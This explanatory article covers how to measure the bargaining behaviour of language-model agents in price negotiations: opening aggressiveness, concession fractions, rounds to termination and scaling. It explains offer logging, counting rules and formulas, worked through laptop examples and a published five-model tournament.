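# Measuring how language-model agents bargain: opening offers, concessions and rounds to termination

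## Price bargaining between language-model agents and the four measures

In price bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of an item. Companies and researchers now have language-model agents do some of this bargaining. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the negotiation so far and decides what to offer or write next. When both sides use an agent, they can bargain from the first offer to the last without a person taking part.

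Agents already trade on behalf of firms and individuals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market among its staff. Agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs that randomly assigned a model to each person, an agent on the stronger model asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and, with several buyers interested, sold it for $65, while an agent on the weaker model asked $40 and came down to $35.

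### The bargaining game

In the simplest version, two agents take turns bargaining over the price of one item. Each has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay (*b*) or the least the seller will accept (*s*). Each agent knows its own reservation price but has to guess its counterpart's. An evaluator who runs the negotiation as an experiment assigns both prices and so knows them.

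One side opens with a price. The other can accept it, walk away, or make a counteroffer, which the first side can then respond to in the same way. The talks end when one side accepts or walks away, or when they reach a limit on the number of rounds. Economists call this alternating offers, and the standard model is Ariel Rubinstein's, from 1982.

If *b* is at least as high as *s*, any price from *s* to *b* leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal would. That range is the zone of possible agreement, and its width, *b* − *s*, is the surplus the two sides have to divide. At an agreed price *p* the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Dividing each gain by the width of the zone gives the surplus shares:

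- buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)
- seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

The two shares add up to one, so haggling inside the zone only moves money from one side to the other. The two sides destroy value only if they fail to agree.

If *b* is lower than *s*, the zone does not exist and the right outcome is no deal, which gives each side a payoff of zero. If the agents close a deal anyway, the buyer has paid more than its limit, the seller has accepted less than its own, or both. Neither agent knows at the start whether the zone exists, and a buyer cannot check whether the seller's stated minimum is a true limit or a bluff. Some worthwhile deals will therefore be lost. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private, no bargaining procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade if both sides join freely, pursue their own interest and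 receive no outside subsidy. A deal rate (the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement) somewhat below 100 percent is not by itself a sign of bad bargaining.

A short transcript in the appendix of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these terms with the sale of a used laptop. The seller's limit is $900 and the buyer's is $1,200, so the zone runs between those two prices and the surplus is $300.

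| Turn | Side | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | offers $1,400 |
| 2 | Buyer | offers $950 |
| 3 | Seller | offers $1,150 |
| 4 | Buyer | offers $1,050 |
| 5 | Seller | accepts $1,050 |

Each side gains $150, a 50/50 split. The seller's first offer was outside the zone, $200 above the most the buyer could pay, but the talks still ended in a deal.

In a companion transcript in the same appendix, the seller needs $1,100 for the laptop and the buyer can pay only $850, so no price suits both. The seller asks $1,300 and the buyer offers $800. Each then states its limit in a message, and the buyer quits. Both end with nothing, which is the correct result.

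### Why the result is not enough

Nobody could reconstruct the laptop talks from the price of $1,050 and the even split alone. If a second seller, also with a limit of $900, had opened at $1,050 and the buyer had accepted immediately, the price, surplus shares and deal rate would have been the same. But the first seller opened $500 above its limit and then conceded $350, while the second would have opened $150 above its limit and conceded nothing.

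Even if two sellers get the same money, the difference between them matters when the buyer changes. The second seller could never have got more than $1,050, even from a buyer ready to pay $1,200. The first seller could still have got a higher price, but risked some buyers seeing $1,400 and leaving. Both sides of this trade-off are well documented among people. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Ambitious first offers brought the side that made them clearly better terms than moderate ones did (a standardised difference of 1.14, which is large by the usual conventions), but they also led to fewer deals (−0.42, from only 13 effects). In the accompanying experiments, anger in the person receiving the offer drove the lost deals. A language model receiving the offer may not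 react in a comparable way, which is one reason to measure agents directly instead of relying on conclusions about people.

Much of the testing of language models in negotiation has nonetheless focused on results. For example, the 2024 paper *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* describes the outcome of a two-sided negotiation in terms of whether a deal closes and, if so, at what price. These measures are appealing because they are easy to record and hard to dispute.

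The agreement rate no longer distinguishes between models. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, and 98.9 percent ended in agreement. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents against a scripted counterpart, a programmed opponent whose rule for making offers the evaluator knows. They found that the leading models almost always close a deal when one is possible but differ in how much of the surplus they take. They criticize earlier benchmarks for recording the outcome an agent reached but not how it got there.

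Surplus share separates strong agents from weak ones better than deal rate does, but it doesn't show what a weak agent is doing wrong. A seller that keeps 30 percent of the surplus may have opened too low, or opened well and then conceded too much. Someone trying to improve the agent would need to know which.

### The four measures and their origins

Four measures try to recover the missing part, using the sequence of offers.

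- Initial aggressiveness is how demanding an agent's first offer is, judged against a private limit or against the price already on the table.
- The concession fraction is the share of the distance between an agent's current offer and its reservation price that it gives up in its next offer.
- Rounds to termination is the number of rounds until the talks end in a deal, a walk-away or the round limit, a count that studies often report under the name "temporal patience".
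- Relative scaling expresses openings and concessions as proportions of the asking price or of an amount set by the agent's private limit, so that a $20 item and a $2,000 item can stand side by side.

Scaling is more a choice than a measurement, and anyone computing openings and concessions has to make it. It has a separate place because the choice can change which of two agents looks bolder.

In an April 2026 paper, Bergemann and colleagues at Yale and Tsinghua assembled this set of measures for language-model agents. They treat the measures as "behavioral drivers", meaning the conduct behind surplus shares and deal rates. The individual measures are older, and the paper traces them to three bodies of work.

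The interest in opening offers comes from research on human negotiation. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and first offers strongly predicted the final price. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which a number heard early pulls later judgements towards it. In the pooled analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, the correlation between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement was 0.62. The effects shrank as negotiations covered more issues, so an opening offer should matter most when the two sides are bargaining only over price.

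The second source is haggling on eBay. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) studied the site's "Best Offer" listings, where a buyer can answer the posted price with a lower one and the two sides can then bargain, making at most three offers each. Buyers did so in more than 25 million listings. The researchers treated the posted price as the seller's first offer and looked for signs of bargaining strength, such as patience, that go with better prices. Both methods carry over to language models. Patient buyers paid less, but the study measured patience by the shipping speed a buyer chose after the purchase, which is very different from counting rounds. In the 2020 journal version, Backus and colleagues add that a third of the interactions end in immediate agreement, so a quick acceptance like the second laptop seller's, with no second offer from either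 side, is ordinary, at least among people.

The third source is automated negotiation, a branch of computer science that built bargaining programs long before language models could bargain. Its best-known event is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which dates from 2010. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) reports that each negotiation in the 2025 edition followed the same pattern as the laptop talks. One side made an opening offer, and the two sides then took turns to accept, make a counter-offer or walk away. One entrant conceded according to the time elapsed, and a trained model controlled the rate. The designer of such a program can look up its rate of concession, but a language model has no such setting, so an observer has to infer the rate from its offers.

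Work on trained bargainers also suggested that opening offers and the length of bargaining were worth measuring. Green and Plunkett (2022), in *The Science of the Deal*, trained an agent to bargain in eBay's Best Offer listings. As a buyer, it made lower opening offers than human buyers did and kept bargaining longer.

### The tournament behind the published figures

Bergemann and colleagues applied the measures in a round-robin tournament among five models: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 buyer-seller pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total, so differences between pairings cannot come from some having easier goods to trade.

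Of the 600 listings, 400 had a zone of possible agreement and 200 did not. A single deal rate over all 600 would mislead, because two faultless agents would reach only 67 percent, while a pair that closed all 600 would have made 200 deals in which at least one side broke its own limit. The paper therefore reports the two groups separately. The main figures for each model in each role are averages over its five opponents on the 400 feasible listings, so each covers at most 2,000 negotiations, and fewer where a measure requires a completed deal.

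The seller always moved first by posting a listing price, and negotiations could last at most 10 rounds. In the paper's sample transcripts, each numbered round is one side's turn, so the laptop deal took five rounds. All the models received instructions based on the same template, which included bargaining advice.

The goods came from Craigslist advertisements and Amazon price histories, and the reservation prices were drawn at random from ranges based on each item's past prices. The seller's reservation price was between 60 and 90 percent of the historical low. The buyer's ranged from 40 percent of the low to the historical high plus a tenth of the difference between the high and the low. Craigslist items have only a posted price, so that price was used as the high and half of it as the low.

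The laptop's historical low and high are $800 and $1,500, so the rule would draw a seller's limit between $480 and $720 and a buyer's limit between $320 and $1,570. The seller in the transcript has a limit of $900, which is above that range. The laptop talks are therefore a worked illustration rather than a typical tournament game, in which the seller's limit for the same laptop would have been at least $180 lower.

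As of December 2026, all five models are several generations old, and Liang and Xu had already moved on to GPT-5.2 by July. The tournament's results are therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent today, but they are useful for learning how the measures behave. The tournament remains the fullest published use of the four measures together.

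## Turning a negotiation into a record that can be measured

All four measures require an ordered list of offers, with the price of each and who made it. Language-model agents don't produce this list on their own. They write sentences, and Bergemann and colleagues note that a price in a sentence can be a binding offer, a hypothetical suggestion or a reference to market data. For example, "I'll take $1,100" is an offer, "What if we said $1,100?" is a suggestion, and "These go for $1,100 online" refers to market data.

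Treating every price mentioned as an offer can badly distort measured concessions. In the laptop talks that ended without a deal, each side made one offer and then stated its limit in a message. Software that counted those limits as offers would record the seller dropping from $1,300 to $1,100 and the buyer rising from $800 to $850. Each would appear to have given up all its remaining room in one step, a concession fraction of 100 percent, although neither made a second offer.

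Contract law has a test for distinguishing offers from mere discussion. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, quoted in CISG-online's *Art. 14 CISG*, a proposal to a specific person is an offer if it is definite enough and shows that the proposer intends to be bound if the other side accepts. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model contract rules, uses the same two requirements. A program can check for a definite price fairly easily, but detecting intention is much harder.

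Even trained people don't always label the same transcript the same way. For *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people haggling aloud over a house, and two research assistants labelled the transcripts. The labels separated new offers from repeats of an earlier price and from comparisons with other houses, such as a remark about one "for 213k". On the 24 transcripts that both assistants labelled, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The scheme also counts any restated price as a repeat offer, even when the speaker is only describing the disagreement, as in a remark that the other side still finds $240,000 too high.

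Simple keyword searches do worse. In Albayaydh and Zhao's *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), agents running a small Llama model divided two goods in free conversation, and a program detected deals by searching for the word ACCEPT. It found 27 agreements in 30 negotiations. The researchers read the other three and found that two were real agreements. In one, an agent had described the "agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word. In the other, an agent had put the word on the same line as the numbers, but the program expected it on its own line. In the third negotiation, an agent had attached ACCEPT to its own new proposal. An earlier run with a cruder version of the program had given a success rate of only 70 percent. In a separate auction test, the program took the first number in each reply as the bid, so it sometimes recorded a step number from the model's reasoning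 instead.

### Recording offers as separate actions

One remedy is to give the agents a formal way to make an offer, and to count nothing else as one. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, agents act through tool calls, which are commands that the model writes and the software carries out:

- `make_offer` puts a price on the table, with an optional side offer.
- `respond_to_offer` accepts or rejects the offer on the table.
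- `send_message` sends free text and has no effect on the state of the bargaining.
- `quit_negotiation` ends the talks without a deal.

Agents can also look up past prices or wait. Each call creates an event with a time, a type, an acting agent and contents. The successful laptop sale produces seven events, not counting any calls that only hand over the turn.

| Event | Turn | Side | Action | Offer open afterwards |
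|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Seller | `make_offer`, $1,400 | Seller's $1,400 |
| 2 | 2 | Buyer | `send_message`, price too high | Seller's $1,400 |
| 3 | 2 | Buyer | `make_offer`, $950 | Buyer's $950 |
| 4 | 3 | Seller | `send_message`, can offer a discount | Buyer's $950 |
| 5 | 3 | Seller | `make_offer`, $1,150 | Seller's $1,150 |
| 6 | 4 | Buyer | `make_offer`, $1,050 | Buyer's $1,050 |
| 7 | 5 | Seller | `respond_to_offer`, accept | None |

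A program can now compute every measure from events 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 without interpreting any language. The buyer never formally rejects the $1,400, but its counter-offer has the same effect. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a stricter message format, in which every acceptance must refer to a specific earlier offer. Software that enforces this rule could catch an agent trying to accept its own proposal.

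The practice of recording offers separately from conversation predates today's agents. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) used *Craigslist* bargaining data from 6,682 conversations in which people chatted freely but entered offers separately, for the partner to accept or reject.

Structured actions give a clean but sometimes incomplete record. If a seller writes "I might manage $1,000" and never files the offer, the log contains no new offer, but the buyer has learned something and may bargain accordingly. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mismatch for the scripted counterpart in their test. Their simulator first fixes the counterpart's action and price, then a language model writes a message to fit, with instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information. This works only when the evaluator controls the opponent's decisions.

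### Extracting terms from the conversation

The alternative is to let the agents talk and have another language model extract the terms from the transcript. This may be the only option for past conversations that lacked structured offers.

Liang and Xu used both free text and structured data. Their agents exchanged messages alongside formal offers and signalled acceptance in a structured field. GPT-4o-mini then read the whole conversation and extracted the agreed quantity and total payment. If it returned no usable numbers, a fixed rule selected the most recent valid structured proposal.

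To check the extraction, the researchers had a model from a different company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeat it on 300 negotiations. The sample included all 24 that had reached the round limit without agreement and both deals that the fixed rule had recovered. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal. In the 276 deals, they agreed on the quantity to within half a unit and differed on the payment in only one, where an agent had entered a price per unit instead of the total. The researchers searched all the negotiations for this error and corrected the four contracts that had it, which changed average surplus shares by at most 0.2 percentage points.

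Four errors barely affect an average over thousands of deals, but each one can badly distort the figures for its own negotiation. Suppose the agents agree on 40 units at $45 each, a total of $1,800. With the study's production cost of $30 a unit, the seller makes $600. If the log records the payment as the unit price of $45 instead of the total, the seller appears to lose $1,155.

The audit is good evidence that a language model can recover final terms when the agents also make structured offers. It is much weaker evidence that a model can recover openings and concessions, because those depend on every offer and the audit checked only the last. Two models can also make the same mistake. Anyone extracting offers from free conversation should have people label a sample of transcripts offer by offer and compare those labels with the model's.

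Structured actions are the better choice when the evaluator controls the setting. Little is lost by using them, since agents can still send messages. Removing the messages altogether, however, changes the bargaining. When Heddaya and colleagues limited people to typing numbers, they made 17.9 new offers per negotiation, compared with 6.06 when they could speak, although the average agreed price was nearly the same.

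### Keeping the words apart from the offers

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) gives a reason not to use an agent's tone as a stand-in for its bargaining position, for example by treating hostile messages as a sign of firmness. In the study, one agent represented self-driving cars and the other human-driven cars, and each claimed a share of the road. They agreed if their claims added up to no more than the whole road within five rounds, which happened in 750 of 1,080 trials. The study used a language model to label the attitude of each message, but calculated the change in each claim directly from the numbers.

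One of the labels, "Push", covers direct attempts to make the other side change its position. The other agent answered a Push with another Push about as often in talks that succeeded (43 percent) as in talks that failed (42 percent). But it lowered its claim in reply 52 percent of the time in successful talks and only 24 percent of the time in failed ones.

Zhou and colleagues tallied words and numbers separately, so these percentages don't show how often the same reply was both hostile and conceding. Their transcripts contain clear mismatches between the two. In one, an agent that had claimed 0.85 of the road wrote "Our bid remains at 0.80". Its opponent later raised its claim from 0.35 to 0.40 while writing "We maintain our stance at 0.40". A log based on the wording would record both agents as holding firm, although the first had conceded and the second had increased its demand.

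### Rules to fix before computing anything

Two people can get different results from the same clean log if they count differently, most obviously when they define a "round" differently. In the laptop transcript, each side's turn has its own number, whereas Zhou and colleagues count a round as complete only when both agents have acted.

| What counts as one round | Sale at $1,050 | Talks without a deal |
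|---|---|---|
| One side's turn | 5 | 4 |
| A pair of turns, including an unfinished pair | 3 | 2 |
| One offer | 4 | 2 |

The successful sale therefore took five rounds if each turn is a round, or three if each pair of turns is, although the agents did the same things. In their transcript of the talks that ended without a deal, Bergemann and colleagues count five rounds because they number the buyer's last message and its exit separately, even though one directly follows the other. The counting rule also changes the effect of a round limit, since ten rounds allow each side about five offers if a round is one turn and ten if it is a pair.

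The seller's listing price should count as its opening offer only if the agent chose it. The selling agent did choose it in the tournament. In the house experiment, the researchers set it at $240,000, so using it as the opening offer would measure their choice. Some sellers' early offers in that experiment went as high as $270,000. The sales convention makes a related distinction, treating a proposal to the public at large as an invitation to make offers unless the proposer clearly indicates otherwise.

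Researchers also need a rule for whether accepting an offer counts as a concession. The laptop seller's last offer was $1,150 and it accepted $1,050, so counting the acceptance raises its total movement from $250 to $350. Either choice is defensible, but it has to be the same for every agent.

Repeated offers should stay in the record as steps of zero. Dropping them makes a stubborn agent look more generous, because its refusals to move disappear from the average. Repeats can be very common, as in the house experiment, where people limited to numbers made 11.3 repeat offers per negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), software fills in any term missing from an agent's offer with the one from the previous offer, so a log could contain a price that the agent did not restate. Such entries need a flag, because a repeat must come from the agent.

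An agent may also withdraw an offer or replace it with a worse one. A simple rule is that only the newest offer can be accepted. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in its contract negotiations. The earlier offer should still remain in the log. If the laptop seller had gone from $1,150 back up to $1,250, its concession fraction for that step would be −40 percent, and deleting either offer would hide the reversal.

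Side offers, such as free delivery, change the value of a deal without changing its price. A seller that holds at $1,150 but adds delivery worth $40 has made a concession that won't appear in a log of prices alone. The evaluator can assign each extra a value in advance, or leave extras out of the calculation and report how often they occur.

Bergemann and colleagues allow up to three tool calls in a turn, so an agent could make more than one offer before its counterpart replies. Only the last offer should count for that turn, because it is the one still open when the counterpart replies. Counting each offer separately would record concessions that the counterpart had no chance to answer.

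Finally, some agents make offers beyond their own limit. If the laptop seller, with its limit of $900, went from $1,000 to $850, it would give up 150 percent of its remaining room. Its remaining room would then be negative, so a further price cut would produce a negative fraction and look like a retreat. The safest course is to keep the offer, flag it as a breach, report breaches separately and stop computing concession fractions for that agent from that point.

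### The fields to log

Albayaydh and Zhao saved their conversations but not the private valuations used in each one, so they could not calculate the efficiency of the two agreements they had rescued. The eBay files on NBER's *best offer sequential bargaining* page are a useful precedent for recording offers, with the timing and status of each. The record of a negotiation between agents should hold the following.

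For each negotiation:

- an identifier, the item and any reference prices the agents could see
- both reservation prices
- the model and version on each side, with its full instructions
- which side moved first, and who chose the listing price
- the round limit and the definition of a round
- how the talks ended (deal, walk-away, round limit or technical failure) and the final terms

For each event:

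- its position in the sequence, the time and the turn number
- the acting side and the type of action
- the price, its currency, and whether it is per unit or a total
- any side offer, in a field of its own
- an identifier for each offer, and for each response the identifier of the offer it answers
- the offer's status: open, accepted, rejected, replaced or withdrawn
- the exact text of any message, apart from the offer
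- any private reasoning the agent wrote, apart from both
- the raw output, with a flag for anything the software filled in, corrected or failed to read

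## Measuring how aggressive the opening offer is

An opening offer is aggressive if it demands much more than the agent needs. To quantify this, an evaluator has to choose which price to measure from and what to divide by. For a buyer's first offer, the evaluator can measure the distance from the buyer's own reservation price or from the price the seller has already named, then divide it by either of those prices or by the width of the zone of possible agreement. Which of two buyers opened more aggressively can depend on which reasonable formula the evaluator uses.

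### The formulas

Bergemann and colleagues use the seller opening ratio for sellers, and gap closure and the reservation ratio for buyers. For either side, one can also divide the distance between the agent's first offer and its own limit by the width of the zone. The table applies all four measures to the two laptop transcripts. The ask is the seller's first offer and the bid is the buyer's.

| Measure | Formula | Sale at $1,050 | Talks without a deal |
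|---|---|---|---|
| Seller opening ratio | ask / *s* | 1,400 / 900 = 1.56 | 1,300 / 1,100 = 1.18 |
| Gap closure | (ask − bid) / ask | 450 / 1,400 = 0.32 | 500 / 1,300 = 0.38 |
| Reservation ratio | (*b* − bid) / *b* | 250 / 1,200 = 0.21 | 50 / 850 = 0.06 |
| Seller's distance in zone widths | (ask − *s*) / (*b* − *s*) | 500 / 300 = 1.67 | undefined |
| Buyer's distance in zone widths | (*b* − bid) / (*b* − *s*) | 250 / 300 = 0.83 | undefined |

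In every row, a higher number means a more aggressive opening.

The seller opening ratio is 1 when the seller opens at its limit. It has no upper bound, and a value below 1 means the seller opened below its limit. The ratio is undefined for a seller with a limit of zero, such as someone who would otherwise throw the laptop away, and it becomes very large when the limit is close to zero.

Gap closure is 0 when the buyer offers the full asking price and 1 when it offers zero. It is negative only if the buyer offers more than the asking price. The name is misleading because a high gap closure means a wide gap between the two prices.

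The reservation ratio also runs from 0, for a bid at the buyer's maximum price, to 1, for a bid of zero. A negative value means that the buyer has bid more than its maximum price. The laptop buyer's ratio was 0.21, so its gain would have been 21 percent of its maximum price if the seller had accepted the bid.

The distance in zone widths uses the same formula as the surplus share, with the opening offer in place of the agreed price. It is the share of the surplus that the agent would get if its counterpart accepted immediately. A value of 1 means the agent opened at the counterpart's limit, and above 1 the counterpart cannot accept without breaking that limit. The laptop seller demanded 167 percent of the surplus and the buyer 83 percent.

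Gap closure and the reservation ratio rank the two buyers in the table in opposite order. The buyer in the failed talks opened more aggressively by gap closure (0.38 against 0.32) but much less aggressively by the reservation ratio (0.06 against 0.21). That buyer could pay at most $850 and bid $800, which was far below the $1,300 ask but only $50 below its limit.

Comparing a buyer with a seller takes more care, because the seller opening ratio starts at 1 and the two buyer measures start at 0. Subtracting 1 from the seller's ratio gives 0.56, the seller's distance from its limit as a fraction of that limit. The reservation ratio measures the same fraction for the buyer, but it cannot exceed 1 unless the buyer bids a negative price, while the seller's figure has no maximum. Measuring both distances in zone widths avoids this problem, because it divides them by the same amount. The seller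 opened $500 from its limit and the buyer $250, so the seller's score is twice the buyer's.

### The published values

In the tournament, Bergemann and colleagues report the following averages for the listings on which a deal was possible.

| Model | Seller opening ratio | Gap closure as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 0.40 |
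| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 0.34 |

The paper's summary tables leave out the reservation ratio, which appears only in an appendix chart of the 25 pairings.

Four of the models are close together as sellers, with o3 far above them, and all five are close together as buyers. For a laptop listed at $1,400, the buyers' range of 0.34 to 0.40 corresponds to bids from $924 down to $840. The paper's performance profiles make this difference look much larger because they rescale each measure so that the lowest model scores 0 and the highest scores 1. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore sit at opposite ends of the buyers' "anchoring power" axis, although their bids on that laptop would differ by only $84. The profiles also label higher values as better, which assumes that aggressive openings work better.

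The paper's text and table don't always agree. The text describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer with "low aggressiveness", but its gap closure of 0.37 is the third highest of the five models, above GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. By this measure, an unaggressive first bid doesn't explain its weak results as a buyer.

### Gap closure depends on the ask

Because gap closure starts from the seller's price, a buyer's score can change even when the buyer does nothing different. The laptop buyer's bid of $950 scores 0.32 against the ask of $1,400, but would score 0.53 against an ask of $2,000. Its reservation ratio would be 0.21 in both cases, because its limit and bid stay the same.

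Conversely, a buyer might follow a simple rule of bidding 65 percent of whatever the seller asks. Its gap closure would always be 0.35, which looks like a steady, moderately firm style.

| Ask | Bid at 65% of the ask | Gap closure | Reservation ratio (limit $1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,050 | $682.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| $1,400 | $910 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| $2,000 | $1,300 | 0.35 | −0.08 |

At an ask of $2,000, this buyer offers $100 more than it can pay, and gap closure does not reflect this. The buyer offers 65 percent of the ask, which exceeds its limit whenever the ask is above about $1,846. A seller that discovered this rule could get a higher bid by asking for more.

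One equation connects the three measures:

1 − gap closure = (1 − reservation ratio) × *b* / (seller opening ratio × *s*)

For the laptop, both sides equal 0.68. Gap closure thus combines how far the buyer stayed below its own limit with two factors the buyer doesn't control: how far the seller opened above its limit and how far apart the two limits were.

The effect could be large in the tournament. The sampling rule allows a laptop seller to have a limit of $600. That seller would ask $1,182 at DeepSeek-V3's average ratio of 1.97 and $1,824 at o3's 3.04. A buyer that bid $700 would have a gap closure of 0.41 against DeepSeek-V3 and 0.62 against o3. If one buyer faced o3 and another faced DeepSeek-V3, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the difference between the sellers.

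The tournament's averages avoid most of this problem and rank the buyers fairly, because every buyer faced the same five sellers over the same listings. However, a buyer that scored 0.40 there cannot be compared with one that scored 0.45 in another study, where the sellers may have asked for more.

A scripted counterpart gives tighter control. Zhang and colleagues decide in advance how harsh the scripted side's first offer will be in each negotiation and reuse those settings for every agent they test. When the scripted seller opens, every buyer responds to the same asking price, so any difference in gap closure comes from the buyers.

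A posted price that the experiment does not change has the same advantage. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) measures buyers' offers on Craigslist bargaining tasks in percentage points of the listing price. It found that a method called TMI led to opening offers 3.74 points lower than a baseline with ordinary thinking, equivalent to a gap closure 0.037 higher. On a laptop listed at $1,400, the difference is about $52. The same unit also works for the rest of the negotiation. Prices then rose 1.78 points more under TMI, so the agreed prices were only 1.95 points lower, allowing for rounding.

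Gap closure also requires the seller to go first, which doesn't always happen. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent opens half the negotiations and the scripted side opens the other half. When a buyer opens, there is no ask to compare with its bid, and the seller's later reply shouldn't be used as the ask because the buyer hadn't seen it when bidding. The reservation ratio still works, but bids made before seeing an ask should be averaged separately from those made after, because the situations differ. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that agreed prices varied with who opened as well as with the seller's initial price.

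### The seller opening ratio depends on how the limits are chosen

An average opening ratio of 3.04 means that sellers asked, on average, for about three times their lowest acceptable price. In the tournament, a sampling rule set every seller's limit well below any price in the item's history, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean an extreme opening offer.

The rule makes it possible to calculate what a seller would score with no bargaining strategy at all. Suppose a seller ignores its own limit and always asks the item's historical high, a figure that either agent can look up. Its opening ratio is then high / *s*. The rule draws *s* evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 times the historical low, and the average of 1/*s* over that range is

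ln(0.9 / 0.6) / (0.3 × low) = 0.405 / (0.3 × low) = 1.35 / low

Multiplying by the high gives an average opening ratio of 1.35 × high / low. The benchmark therefore depends only on how widely the item's price has varied.

| Item | High / low | Average ratio for a seller asking the high |
|---|---|---|
| Any Craigslist item | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| The used laptop ($1,500 / $800) | 1.88 | 2.53 |
| A Dyson hair dryer ($429.99 / $365.49) | 1.18 | 1.59 |

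The hair dryer is the example listing in the paper's appendix. The Craigslist figure is the same for every item because the advertised price serves as the historical high and half of it as the historical low. A Craigslist seller's limit is therefore always between 30 and 45 percent of the advertised price, so a seller that opened at the advertised price would ask for 2.70 times its limit on average. Even a seller that opened at the historical low would average 1.35 times its limit.

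The four lower models' averages of 1.97 to 2.14 are above the hair dryer benchmark but below the Craigslist benchmark of 2.70. o3's average of 3.04 is above both, though only about 13 percent above the Craigslist benchmark.

The same published averages could reflect very different behaviour. If all the items had been Craigslist items, and the asks did not depend on the sellers' limits, o3 would have opened on average at about 1.13 times the advertised price. The other four "aggressive" sellers would have opened below the advertised price, at roughly 0.73 to 0.79 times it on average. If all the items had been like the hair dryer, o3 would have asked about 1.9 times the historical high and the others 1.2 to 1.3 times it.

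The benchmark doesn't account for the mix of items, which matters a great deal. The full catalogue has 1,402 Craigslist and 930 Amazon listings. Weighting the two benchmarks in that proportion gives about 2.26, slightly above the four lower models and well below o3. This figure is at best a rough guide, because it assumes one hair dryer is typical of all the Amazon goods, and the 400 listings behind the averages may have had a different mix.

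The benchmark also does not account for the restriction to listings on which a deal was possible. A deal is more likely to be possible when the seller's limit is low, so the restriction raises the average ratio. The effect is small. If the researchers kept only the draws that allowed a deal, the Craigslist benchmark rises from 2.70 to 2.72 and the hair dryer's from 1.59 to 1.63.

The ranking of the sellers still holds. All five models sold the same goods with the same limits, and o3's average ratio was 42 to 54 percent higher than the others'. But the ratio doesn't show whether any model asked a high price by market standards. To measure that, the evaluator should divide the asking price by a reference price that the agents could see. The laptop seller's $1,400 is 0.93 times the historical high of $1,500, so the seller opened a little below the top of the laptop's past price range.

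The laptop example also shows why opening ratios from different studies should not be compared. The seller in the transcript scores 1.56, but the same ask would have scored between 1.94 and 2.92, averaging 2.37, if the limit had been drawn by the tournament's rule.

The reservation ratio has the same weakness. A bid of $950 scores 0.05 for a buyer that can pay $1,000 and 0.37 for one that can pay $1,500. If a buyer's bids don't respond to its limit, its reservation ratio will rise whenever the evaluator raises that limit. A plot of first bids against limits will show whether the bids respond. Some agents do adjust their openings. Liang and Xu compared opening offers with a theoretical benchmark and found that buyers with different private types opened differently. Sellers, which could not see the buyer's type, opened as if they were facing an average buyer.

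### Measuring against the zone, or against public price limits

Zone widths are easy to interpret, but they depend on the other side's limit, which the agent cannot know. A seller that needs $900 and asks $1,400 scores 1.67 if the buyer can pay $1,200, 5 if the buyer can pay $1,000, and 0.75 if the buyer can pay $1,570, even though the seller has the same information and makes the same offer each time. The measure shows how an opening compared with what was available, not how bold the agent meant to be.

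The score is also unstable when the zone is narrow. If the buyer's limit is $910, the zone is $10 wide and the ask of $1,400 scores 50. Adding one such negotiation to 99 that scored 1.67 would raise the average to 2.15 but leave the median unchanged, so the median is safer to report.

When the two limits are equal, the zone's width is zero and the measure is undefined. When there is no zone, the formula still gives a number, but it is misleading. In the failed laptop talks, with limits of $1,100 and $850, the seller's formula gives 200 / −250 = −0.80, which looks like an offer below the seller's minimum, although the seller opened $200 above it. These cases have to be removed before averaging.

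Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measure openings from the centre of the zone instead. An opening's distance from the centre, in zone widths, is its distance from the agent's own limit minus one half, so the laptop seller opens 1.17 widths above the centre and the buyer 0.33 below it. If the distance is calculated as price minus centre, its sign has to be reversed for buyers, because an aggressive buyer opens below the centre.

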